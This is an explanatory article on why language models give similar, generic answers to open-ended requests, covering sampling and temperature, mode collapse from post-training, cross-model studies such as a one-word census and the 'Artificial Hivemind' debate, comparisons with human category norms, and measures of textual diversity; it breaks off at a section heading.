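# Why language models give generic answers when asked for something novel or divisive

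## What makes a model's answer generic, and how does a model pick its words?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Some requests have one right answer, like the capital of France. Others, like a request for a metaphor, a bakery name or a divisive opinion, have thousands of acceptable answers. On these open requests, models often give different people the same answer. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to pick any English word, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

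A generic answer is close to what most models, or most texts, would give to the same request. Whether an answer is generic depends on how it compares with other answers, so nobody can tell from a single reply whether the next person will get it too.

### From probabilities to words

A model writes its answer one word at a time rather than looking up a finished one. At each step, it uses the text so far to give every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (These "words" are technically tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words.) *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of "So long and thanks for", with the vocabulary reduced to four words for simplicity. "All" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one of the four and adds it to the text, then the model computes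 new probabilities for the next word. This process repeats several hundred times to produce a page of prose.

The simplest method, called greedy decoding, is to pick the most probable word every time. The same prompt then always yields the same text, which Jurafsky and Martin call "generic and often quite repetitive", since every word in it is the most predictable one available. The alternative is sampling, which means drawing each word at random in proportion to its probability. Sampling adds variety, but the vocabulary has many odd words, and although each has a tiny probability, together they come up often enough to produce some weird sentences.

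Temperature is the usual compromise. The software divides the model's raw scores by a number τ before turning them into probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so that they add up to 1:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature (τ) below 1 makes the likely words even more likely, and a temperature above 1 brings the words' probabilities closer together. In the textbook's example, τ = 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and τ = 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while τ = 10 gives all four words nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. Many systems also exclude the least likely words. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9, for instance, draws only from the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9.

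Users cannot always change these settings. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, requests to Claude Opus 5 return an error if they set the temperature to anything but the default, as they did on Opus 4.7.

### Five answers and two users

Suppose an open request has five possible answers, each a single word, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. If two people ask separately, the chance that both get the top answer is 0.50 × 0.50, the chance that both get the second is 0.20 × 0.20, and so on. The five products add up to 0.325, so about one pair of users in three gets the same answer.

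| Temperature | Probabilities of the five answers | Chance that two users match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77, 0.12, 0.07, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.34, 0.21, 0.19, 0.15, 0.11 | 0.23 |

Halving the temperature nearly doubles the match rate. Doubling the temperature brings the rate close to 0.20, the lowest possible with five answers, but the example makes high temperatures look better than they are because all five answers are good. In a real vocabulary, flattening the probabilities also makes nonsense more likely.

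The example also involves no error. The model samples words according to its own probabilities, and half of all users still get the same word.

A model can rank a dull answer first even when few people would call it the best one. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained an early neural dialogue system on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. Its top-ranked reply to "How old are you?" was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79 (nearer zero means likelier). "Twenty-five" ranked far lower, at −1.64. Part of the reason is that "I don't know" was common in the training data, appearing in 0.45% of sentences. It is also a plausible reply to almost any question, as *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) points out, whereas the probability of replying with an age is split among many possible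 ages. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) makes the more general point that dull replies are similar to each other while interesting ones differ, so a search for the single likeliest reply keeps returning a dull one.

### From base model to assistant

The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues text rather than following instructions. Given "Name a tree", it may well continue with "Name a flower", as a quiz sheet would.

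Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the replies in example conversations that show how an assistant should respond. In the next stage, preference training, people or a model of their judgements compare two replies to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. One well-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a reward model to predict which of two replies people would prefer, then trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Many developers also add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

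The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has published every stage of one such process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes base training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Base training took about 47 days for the larger version of the model, and all of the post-training took about nine. The change from a model that continues a quiz sheet to one that answers it therefore happens in a short final part of training.

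The order of the stages also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models from stage to stage. Preference training comes before reinforcement learning in OLMo 2 but after it in Apertus 1.5, which has one more alignment stage at the end. One branch of Olmo 3 skips supervised fine-tuning. "Post-training" therefore covers several different recipes, and a finding about one may not apply to another.

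Any of these stages could concentrate probability on a few answers when many would be valid, a problem called mode collapse. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) notes that the term comes from an older type of generative network. One suspected cause of mode collapse in language models is typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text when quality is equal.

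### Four things that look alike

People who complain about generic output tend to conflate four problems: a model repeats itself, different models give similar answers, answers stay close to the most common one, and answers rely on stereotypes. Any one of these can occur without the others.

Within-model repetition means that one model gives similar answers each time it is asked. Hamilton looked for it in 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, using prompts that varied the storyteller's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation. The newest of the three, gpt-3.5-turbo, often named characters Amara, Rachel and Mary, whichever storyteller the prompt described. The evidence, a count of detected topics plus reading by hand, is fairly rough, but it shows that repetition can persist when the prompt changes.

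Between-model convergence means that different models give similar answers to the same request. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studies both convergence and within-model repetition. The five-answer example shows how the two can differ. If a second model has the same five probabilities in reverse order, its most likely answer is the first model's least likely. Two answers from the same model still match 33% of the time, but an answer from one model matches an answer from the other only 11% of the time. Within-model repetition is a problem for someone who wants ten ideas from one chatbot, while convergence matters more to a teacher reading thirty essays that pupils wrote with different chatbots.

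A model can repeat itself, or agree with another model, without giving the modal answer, meaning the most frequent answer in the whole pool. Parikh asked each model for a cheese eight times, and Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" every time, though the usual answer is cheddar. Asked for a fruit, it answered "mango" all eight times, as did GPT-5.6 Terra, from a rival company, though mango was not the modal answer either.

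Stereotyping concerns what a text implies about people. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) defines it as the spread of reductive generalisations about social groups, and distinguishes it from erasure, in which a group hardly appears in the output at all. A hundred stories about nurses could have a hundred different plots and still make every nurse a woman, which a test of textual similarity would miss. A model that answers "oak" whenever it has to name a tree is repetitive but stereotypes nobody. The difference between stereotyping and repetition matters most for divisive requests, where a model may write on behalf of a political or religious group. The sentences can vary from one attempt to the next while each attempt exaggerates the group's best-known traits and leaves out its internal differences.

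Varied wording can mislead in the same way. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) gives the example of a system that alternates between "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I haven't the foggiest", which all mean the same thing.

Whether sameness is bad depends on the part of the answer. Dhingra gives the example of a person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. Every answer should agree on the drug interactions and avoid dangerous doses, but the range of treatments suggested should be wide.

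### A good reply that everybody gets

Jiang and colleagues asked a set of models to write a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help. Two of them, qwen-max and qwen-plus, gave exactly the same reply: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The motto is serviceable on its own, since it is short, covers all three themes and sounds like the pages it is meant for. A customer would have little to complain about unless a competitor had the same motto.

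Both of those models come from Alibaba and may well share much of their training, so their similarity is weak evidence of convergence across companies. In a better example from the same study, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of slim phone cases. Such examples show that models from different companies can converge, but not how often they do. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the similarity Jiang and colleagues measured is what answers to the same prompt have in common, though they still find some of it under a stricter test.

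The motto does show why ordinary quality checks miss the problem. A rater who sees one reply, or two side by side, judges whether each is apt and well made, but can't see that the model gives similar replies in many other conversations. Quality and sameness can even increase together. Parikh cites earlier research in which writers with help from GPT-4 produced stories that were better and also more alike.

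### Where the complaint comes from

In 2015, Li and colleagues tried to reduce replies like "I don't know" by also scoring each reply on how well it predicted the message it answered. An evasive reply scores poorly because it fits every message. On Twitter conversations, this raised the number of distinct word pairs per generated word from 0.107 to 0.270. The modern discussion starts in November 2022 with *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous researcher janus. It compared an OpenAI model called text-davinci-002 with the older base model davinci. Asked "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply each time, to the effect that there is no one answer, and many of its words had probabilities above 99%. Asked for a random number up to 100, it heavily favored 97, while davinci spread its probability fairly evenly. Raising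 the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent. janus blamed RLHF in the post's original title, but retracted that explanation eleven days later in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* because OpenAI had not used RLHF on the model. The observations still held. Commenters pointed to OpenAI's documentation, which described supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on highly rated model outputs. In March 2023 a follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found no fixation on 97 in text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. One commenter was unconvinced and thought the test measured the wrong thing. According to an anecdote in janus's post, OpenAI staff had once pushed a model so hard towards cheerful text that its stories kept turning into wedding parties. The commenter argued that each next word in such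 a story could be quite unpredictable even though the story would still end at a wedding.

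## How often do different models give the same answer when any answer would do?

The wedding argument depends on the gap between a single word and the story around it. A one-word answer has no such gap, because the next word is the whole answer. Comparing two such answers only requires checking whether they match. For the One-Word Census, Parikh wrote 96 prompts that each have many valid answers, such as "Name a tree", "Name a condiment", "Name a virtue" and "Pick a word". Each prompt was followed by "Reply with one word only." Every model answered every prompt eight times, in separate conversations, at a requested temperature of 1.

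The 105 models come from more than twenty developers and range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol. Parikh queried them between July and early October 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. They returned 78,348 valid answers, about 97% of those requested.

### Oak, oak, oak

In 28 of the 96 categories, one word makes up at least 80% of all answers. Oak makes up 95% of the trees, so if two people each ask a randomly chosen model for a tree, both get "oak" about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). In the median category, the top answer has a 58% share, so two random answers match at least a third of the time. "Serendipity" has a smaller share of the answers to "Pick a word", at 46%, but that prompt allows any word in the dictionary.

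The 87 major-lab models' answers are at least as concentrated as those of the full set, so small or eccentric models don't account for this result.

The percentages depend on the wording, though, sometimes heavily. "Name a gemstone" gave one of the most even spreads in the census, with diamond at 30%, sapphire at 27%, ruby at 21% and emerald at 14%. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for "a precious stone" instead, 88% of the answers were "diamond". The figure of 28 categories also depends on which 96 categories Parikh chose, and a list with more categories like gemstones would have made the models look more varied.

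The answers are fairly stable over time. Parikh had put 31 of the prompts to an earlier group of models in July, and 41 of those models were still available in the autumn. The top answer changed in only two categories, from sapphire to diamond and from ant to butterfly. Overall, the answers differed no more between July and the autumn than between two random halves of the same data.

### Mustard for those who don't say ketchup

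When models don't give the most common answer, they mostly give the same alternative. Among condiments other than ketchup, 91% of the answers are "mustard". Tesla makes up 95% of the inventors other than Edison, and broccoli makes up 83% of the vegetables other than carrots. In each of these categories, the top answer accounts for at least 75% of all answers. If ketchup accounts for 75%, ketchup and mustard together make up almost 98%, which leaves about 2% for every other condiment.

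How far a model strays from the most common answer is a fairly stable trait. When Claude Opus 4.5 gives a different answer, 82% of the time it is the second or third most common in the pool. For Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, the figure is 18%. Even a request for something unusual tends to produce a new most common answer, as a test with unusual fruit showed.

Models from the same family also share some rare answers. Of the 93 models with a relative in the census, 56 had rare answers most similar to a relative's, compared with about 43 expected from their general habits. But the agreement extends well beyond families.

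### Scoring a single model

To compare models, Parikh calculates each one's answer-choice surprisal, which measures how improbable its answers are given what all the other models said:

$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} -\log_2 \frac{n_k+1}{N_k+V_k}$$

Here K is the number of answers the model gave, and n is how many times the other models gave the same answer to the same prompt. N is the total number of answers the other models gave to that prompt, and V is the number of different answers. Without the 1 added to n, an answer that no other model gave would have a probability of zero and infinite surprisal.

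Suppose the other 104 models name 832 trees: 790 oaks, 30 maples and 12 willows. The model under test answers "oak" six times, "maple" once and "baobab" once, so there are four different answers across all the models. Each "oak" has a probability of 791/836 and adds 0.08 bits. "Maple" (31/836) adds 4.75 bits and "baobab" (1/836) adds 9.71. The average over the eight answers is 1.87 bits, nearly all of it from "maple" and "baobab". A model that answered "maple" all eight times would score 4.75.

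A score of 1 bit corresponds to a typical probability of one half, and each further bit halves that probability. Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest score, at 1.00. Phi-4 has the highest, at 5.30, or a typical probability of about one in forty. Of the 105 models, 64 score between 1.00 and 1.63, so a difference of a few places in the ranking means little.

The score compares a model with the rest of the group, so it could just reflect which models were in the group. To check this, Parikh rescored every model with all its relatives removed from the comparison. The ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.993, where 1 means an identical order).

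### Two ways to be unusual

A model can score high because it consistently prefers an unusual answer or because its answers vary widely. The census distinguishes these cases by also counting how many different answers each model gives in eight tries.

| Model | Answers other than the pool's top answer | Different answers in eight tries | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 73% | 5.0 | 5.30 |
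| WizardLM-2 | 55% | 4.0 | 3.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 56% | 1.5 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51% | 1.6 | 1.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21% | 1.2 | 1.00 |

WizardLM-2 and Llama 4 Scout give something other than the top answer about equally often. But WizardLM-2 gives four different answers in eight tries, while Llama 4 Scout mostly repeats one or two.

Parikh separated random variation from the models' preferences by running the census again at temperature 0, where a model should always give its most probable answer. WizardLM-2's surprisal fell from 3.04 to 0.94, the lowest of any model, so its preferences are very conventional once the random variation is removed. Phi-4's surprisal also fell, to 3.32, but was still the highest.

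A major limitation of this test is that the temperature setting made no difference to the variety of answers for 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5. Parikh got around this by scoring only each model's most frequent answer in each category. On that measure, Claude Fable 5, which consistently answered gouda, scores 1.81, while Claude Sonnet 5 scores 1.08. Both come from Anthropic, so models from the same developer can have different default answers.

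Reasoning makes answers more conventional. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, and 25 of those in the census let the user switch it off. Their average surprisal was 2.10 bits with reasoning off and 1.54 with it at the default setting, which means the typical probability rose from about 23% to 34%. Surprisal was lower at the default setting for 22 of the 25. Default settings therefore cause some of the sameness that users see, though even with reasoning off these models are far more conventional than Phi-4.

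### Repetition without agreement

A model can also keep giving the same answer without agreeing with other models. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) gave 165 models ten one-word tasks, including naming a random city, naming a favourite colour and flipping a coin. Each task was run in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, usually 30 times each. For the median combination of model, task and language, the most common answer made up 71% of replies.

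The top answers often differed between models. Asked in English for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while GPT-4o divided its answers mainly among 42, 37 and 57. Bruckner measured the distance between answer distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no answers in common). The median distance was 0.075 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.489 between different models. This gap is large enough that customers can use the answers to check whether a service is running the model it advertises.

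This contradicts the census less than it seems to. A fingerprint needs only some differences across forty combinations of task and language, and two models that both answer "oak" may still tend to pick different numbers. No number from 1 to 100 is as obvious a choice as oak is among trees. Bruckner also switched reasoning off wherever possible, which should make models less alike, according to Parikh's results.

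Comparing models on a single answer may also hide differences in the other answers they would give. In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) asked nine models for a ranked list of 25 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from Jiang and colleagues. They grouped answers with the same meaning and compared the lists, giving more weight to the top ranks. The models agreed more than chance would predict on 93 of the 100 requests.

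The overlap was small, however. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.24 for the 24 narrowest requests and 0.03 for the 13 broadest, which included the meaning of life and metaphors for time. Part of this difference comes from the method, because Wigler and Tsfasman use low agreement as one of the signs that a request is broad. When they gave the models personas to adopt, a simple classifier still identified which of the nine models had written the answers 88% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. So models can share a first answer but have quite different lists after it, which someone who asks for one tree and takes the first reply won't see.

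### The same question put to people

People have favourites too, and if 95% of them also said "oak", the models' agreement would need little explanation. Psychologists have long collected category norms, which record the examples people give when they hear a category name. Parikh compared the models' answers with a well-known American set of norms that Van Overschelde, Rawson and Dunlosky published in 2004. It records how many people gave each answer first and shares 20 categories with the census.

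| Measure | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the top answer, 20 categories | 69% | 36% |
| Average number of answers with more than a 5% share, 20 categories | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Share of the top answer with one vote per model, 14 categories | 75% | 34% |
| Effective number of answers with one vote per model, 14 categories | 2.2 | 8.9 |

The comparison in the first two rows is unfair because each person contributes one first answer but each model contributes eight. The pool therefore mixes repetition within a model with agreement between models. For the last two rows, Parikh gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories where the full human distribution was available. This widened the gap between people and models, with people's effective number of answers four times the models'. The effective number is how many equally common answers would be as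 spread out as the actual mix.

Models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. Oak was the first tree named by 31% of people. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. Still, 92% of the models' answers matched one that some person had given.

The two exceptions are occupations and countries. "Doctor" was the top occupation for both groups, with 33% of people's answers and 32% of the models'. For countries, 66% of people named the United States, where they live, which gave them a shared default that models don't have. The models named the United States twice in 820 answers, and their other answers were spread over Japan, France and Canada.

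That points to a weakness in the comparison. The people were American undergraduates around 2004, who are more alike than a chatbot's worldwide users, and Parikh expects a broader group to give more varied answers. Local differences also show up in *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing*, for which Zheng, Brady and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,011 Australians aged 18 to 85. For fruit, their two most common first answers were apple and banana, but for precious stones they were diamond and opal, which Australia is known for.

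The procedures also differed. The American participants had 30 seconds to list as many examples as they could, and Parikh used only the first, while the models had to give exactly one. Kantner and Lindsay (2014), in *Category Exemplars Normed in Canada*, offer some reassurance because they found similar results with a third procedure. They asked students to write down the first four examples that came to mind and not to "try to be fancy". For the top Canadian answers, the share of people who gave each one first correlated at 0.74 with the American figures, or 0.88 without the "country" category. This correlation shows that the same answers are popular under both procedures, but it would stay high even if one procedure doubled the share for every top answer. The comparison between models and people therefore supports a large gap, but not a precise ratio of 69 to 36.

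*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match in procedure. Models answered the same multiple-choice questions that about 50 people in Amsterdam and about 50 in Nottingham had answered in an earlier experiment, with 14 questions per city. Some instructions were simply to pick an option, while others were to choose the same option as an unknown partner. The measure was the chance that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer.

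The models matched each other more often than people did when the instruction was just to pick an answer. When the aim was to match, people caught up, and in Nottingham they clearly did better than the models. People can therefore find the obvious answer when they have a reason to, but many choose something else when they don't. The main comparison used only seven models from three families, and Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family agree more, which may partly explain why the models matched more often when just picking.

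More reasoning didn't help the models give matching answers. GPT-oss-120B, for example, often ended its reasoning with an arbitrary rule such as taking the first option, which doesn't help when the order is shuffled. In Parikh's census, however, reasoning increased agreement, perhaps because a category like trees has a familiar example that models can settle on.

Models can also give different answers when told to agree. *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an informal experiment on LessWrong, told five older reasoning models, including GPT-5, to match each other's answers to 75 short prompts. All five answered "Paris" to "A capital in Europe", but they matched less often on more open-ended prompts. On average, a model matched 1.6 to 1.8 of the other four.

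### From one word to a page

The one-word limit could create some of the agreement, since it rules out answers that need a phrase, such as "a weeping willow". Parikh repeated the test without the limit, and oak's share was 94% instead of 95%. The limit mattered more for names. The most common painter was Picasso with the limit and Van Gogh, whose name takes two words, without it. The ranking of individual models was also less stable, with a rank correlation of 0.58 between the two versions. The evidence that the models as a group concentrate on a few answers is therefore stronger than the evidence for how any one model ranks.

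Exact matches are rarer in longer writing, because a story involves many choices. Suppose a story needs ten, such as a name, a town, a job and a tree, and two models match on each one 60% of the time, independently of the others. Their stories would match on all ten only 0.6% of the time, so an exact comparison would miss most of the similarity. On average the stories would still share six of the ten choices, and a reader of both would notice.

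Choices in a real story aren't independent, either. A lighthouse makes a storm and a keeper more likely, so one conventional choice early on can lead to several others, while an unusual opening might make them all less likely. The census can't show which happens more often. It also doesn't measure tone, style or argument structure, and all its prompts are in English, so "oak" may be the default tree of English text rather than of language models in general.

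## How is sameness measured in longer text, and what can the measures get wrong?

Two long answers rarely match word for word, even when they make the same point. Researchers therefore score partial overlap, and the result depends on whether they compare wording, meaning or ideas.

### Shared words

The simplest measures look at wording. An n-gram is a run of n words, and distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total:

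$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different }n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of }n\text{-grams}}$$

In 2015, Li and colleagues counted the distinct word pairs in generated text and divided by the total number of words. Such ratios are easy to compute and catch verbatim repetition, but a model can score well by rewording a single idea.

Distinct-n scores also depend on how much text is measured. Distinct-1, for example, is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Words like "the" and "of" recur in every answer, so the score falls as more answers are pooled, even if each new answer is as original as the last. Suppose one writer's 100-word answer contains 70 different words, and ten such answers contain 350 between them. Distinct-1 falls from 0.70 to 0.35. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) had 50 answers per prompt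 from each model but only about three from people, so distinct-n would have made the models look repetitive whatever they wrote.

Davey's team compared two answers at a time instead and averaged over all pairs, which removes the effect of pool size. They cut each text into overlapping runs of four characters, because Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, and calculated the share of runs that two texts have in common:

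$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

"River" contains the four-letter runs "rive" and "iver", and "rivers" contains those two plus "vers". The words share two of the three runs, so they score 0.67.

### Similar meanings

Embedding similarity tries to get past wording. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if the texts have nothing to do with each other. For n answers with embeddings z, the mean over all pairs is

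$$\bar{c}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{z_i\cdot z_j}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_j\rVert}$$

A pairwise similarity measure compares every answer with every other, so fifty answers make 1,225 pairs. It can detect a paraphrase that distinct-n would miss, but its score is affected by everything that makes two texts alike, including their topic, language, length and tone.

The mean similarity also doesn't show how the answers are distributed. Suppose 80% of a pool of metaphors compare time to a river, 10% to a thief and 10% to a weaver. Two random answers share an idea 66% of the time (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01). If pairs with the same idea have a similarity of 0.85 and other pairs 0.70, the mean is 0.80. A pool containing only loosely reworded river metaphors has the same mean if every pair has a similarity of 0.80.

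Schaeffer and colleagues tested how well embedding similarity shows whether two answers share an idea. For the median of 15 prompts, a pair of answers that shared an idea had higher similarity than a pair that didn't about 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so embedding similarity is a fairly weak guide to whether answers share an idea.

Subtracting the mean similarity from 1 gives a measure of spread, called Rao's quadratic entropy (strictly, the mean then includes each answer's comparison with itself). If every model contributes equally many answers, the total spread Q divides exactly into two parts:

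$$Q_{\text{total}}=Q_{\text{within models}}+Q_{\text{between models}}$$

Splitting the total spread of responses into spread within models and spread between models helps distinguish a model repeating itself from different models giving similar answers. Schaeffer's team collected 9,000 metaphors from 15 models and found an average total spread of 0.341, of which 0.191 was within models. The remaining 0.150, or 44%, came from differences between models.

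### The effective number of ideas

Another approach is to label the idea in each answer and look at how common each label is. If p is the share of answers with a given idea, the effective number of ideas is the exponential of the entropy:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr)$$

Ten equally common ideas give an effective number of 10, and two give 2. For the pool with shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, the sum is 0.639 and the effective number is 1.9, almost the same as for two equally common ideas. But the next answer from this pool has an 80% chance of being a river, while each idea in the two-idea pool has a 50% chance of coming next. The effective number should therefore be reported with the share of the most common idea.

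The effective number also depends on how narrow the labels are. If a stricter reader relabels half of the river answers as streams, the shares become 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the effective number rises to 3.3 even though the texts haven't changed.

### Would a second answer be any use?

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as the same answer. The researchers judged 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with their judgement on 79% of the remaining 100 pairs.

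The model answers each prompt ten times, and a classifier sorts the answers into groups. It compares each new answer with a random member of every existing group, and an answer that matches none of them starts a new one. The number of groups among k answers is the model's distinct-k score, which, unlike the similarly named distinct-n, doesn't involve n-grams. Two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, averaged 1.8 and 2.9 groups in ten answers, respectively.

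The classifier's mistakes can build up, because a new answer is compared with every existing group and starts a new one only if it is judged different from all of them. If the classifier wrongly merged one in five pairs of different answers at random, an answer that differed from nine existing groups would start a new group only 13% of the time (0.8 to the ninth power). Real mistakes probably fall mostly on borderline pairs, so the distortion should be smaller, but it would still lower high scores more than low ones.

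A bigger problem is that bad answers can be very varied. The highest distinct-k score, 6.7, went to Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculate a score that includes quality:

$$U_k=\frac{w_1d_1u_1+\dots+w_kd_ku_k}{w_1+\dots+w_k},\qquad w_i=p^{\,i-1}$$

Here u is an answer's quality from 1 to 10, and d is 1 for an answer that starts a new group and 0 for a repeat. The probability p that the user asks for another answer is set to 0.8, so the weight w falls with each answer. Three different answers of quality 8 have a utility of 8.0, but if the second repeats the first, the utility drops to 5.4.

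Llama 3.2 1B scores 2.8 by this measure, below GPT-4o's 3.3. The quality scores come from a reward model, so any bias in that model carries over into the measure. Measures without a quality term don't penalize nonsense. Davey's team found that the smallest Gemma 3 models looked unusually diverse in Japanese and Basque, but when they read the output, much of it was incoherent.

### Fifty answers from each model

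Jiang and colleagues measured the embedding similarity of models' answers to real user requests. They extracted 26,070 open-ended queries from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 58% of these asked for creative content, but they measured similarity on only 100 of the queries. They tested more than 70 models, and the main paper covers 25 of them in detail. Each model answered each query 50 times at temperature 1, with top-p sampling at 0.9.

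The 50 answers a model gave to the same query had a mean similarity above 0.8 in 79% of combinations of model and query. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, for instance, averaged 0.81. Answers paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Answers were only slightly less similar when prompts were more open-ended. Across 42 models, answers to prompts rated as highly open-ended had an average similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for less open-ended ones. Jiang's team take this to mean that models don't use the extra freedom. It could also mean that the measure mostly picks up other things the answers have in common.

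They also tested whether answers from different models are distinguishable. For each query, they took the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers and counted how many models had written them. If every model wrote in its own distinctive way, all 50 would come from one model, but the average was about eight models. For the opposite extreme, Schaeffer's team calculated that a random draw of 50 answers would include about 22 of the 25 models (25 × 0.875), since it would miss any given model about 12.5% of the time. Eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing. Nobody has measured what 25 independent human writers would score, so it's hard to say whether eight is high.

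The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang's team reduced the embeddings of 1,250 answers to two dimensions, plotted them and described the result as "just two primary clusters". Answers in the larger cluster compared time to a river, and those in the smaller one compared it to a weaver.

### Mostly rivers

In September 2026, Schaeffer's team re-examined this example. Jiang's team gave them the answers of 43 models from the original study, and they collected new answers from 15 mostly newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. These 15 models wrote 50 metaphors each about time and about eleven other topics, such as love, food and the Internet.

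The two-dimensional plot captured only 25% to 41% of the variance in the new embeddings, depending on the topic, and about 18% in the original ones.

Schaeffer's team then used three methods to look for clusters in the full embeddings or large slices of them. A mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping groups, found far more than two clusters: between 22 and 41 per topic in the new answers, and at least 42 in the original answers about time.

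The other two methods found five and four clusters in the original answers at their normal settings, but both found exactly two at deliberately coarse settings. On random subsets of the original answers, the same size as the new collection, they found between one and three. So the claim that clustering never gives two clusters holds only for the mixture model. Mixture models can also split data too finely, and 42 clusters of embeddings may not represent 42 different ideas.

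Reading the answers gives better evidence. Schaeffer's team had a language model, Claude Fable 5, label what each answer compares time to.

| | New answers | New answers with one metaphor | Original answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 750 | 617 | 2,150 |
| River | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Weaver | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
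| Effective number of metaphors | 6.2 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

The shares can add up to more than 100% because some answers contain several metaphors. For 198 of 200 answers, a second copy of the labelling model, given only the texts, produced the same label for whether a river was present.

Few answers in either set use a weaver, so the description of two clusters was wrong. The correction hardly makes the models look more inventive, since nine in ten of the original answers used a river. It matters more for possible remedies, because the models already produce answers that use thieves, sculptors and candles without special prompting.

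A few models that list several ideas in one answer can greatly raise the effective number. In the new set, 132 answers listed several metaphors, and all of them came from five of the 15 models. Without these lists, the effective number falls from 6.2 to 1.9. In the original set, a single model that answered with brainstorming lists raised it from 2.1 to 7.1. According to Dhingra, current models tend to put variety within one answer rather than across repeated answers. The larger figure isn't wrong, since someone who receives a list does see more ideas, but it is a poor guide to how often two users get the same suggestion.

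Time is also an unusually narrow topic. When Claude Fable 5 assigned one idea to each of 100 answers per topic, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time, compared with 23% of those about nature. Only the topic "change" had a higher share, at 72%.

Different measures can put the same topic near opposite ends of a ranking. Of the twelve topics, time was the least varied by the mean similarity of each model's own answers, but the second most varied by effective rank. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the shares of variance along each direction in the embedding space, so it depends on how many directions the answers spread in, not on how far they spread. The answers about time differ only slightly, but in many ways.

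### How alike are two different ideas?

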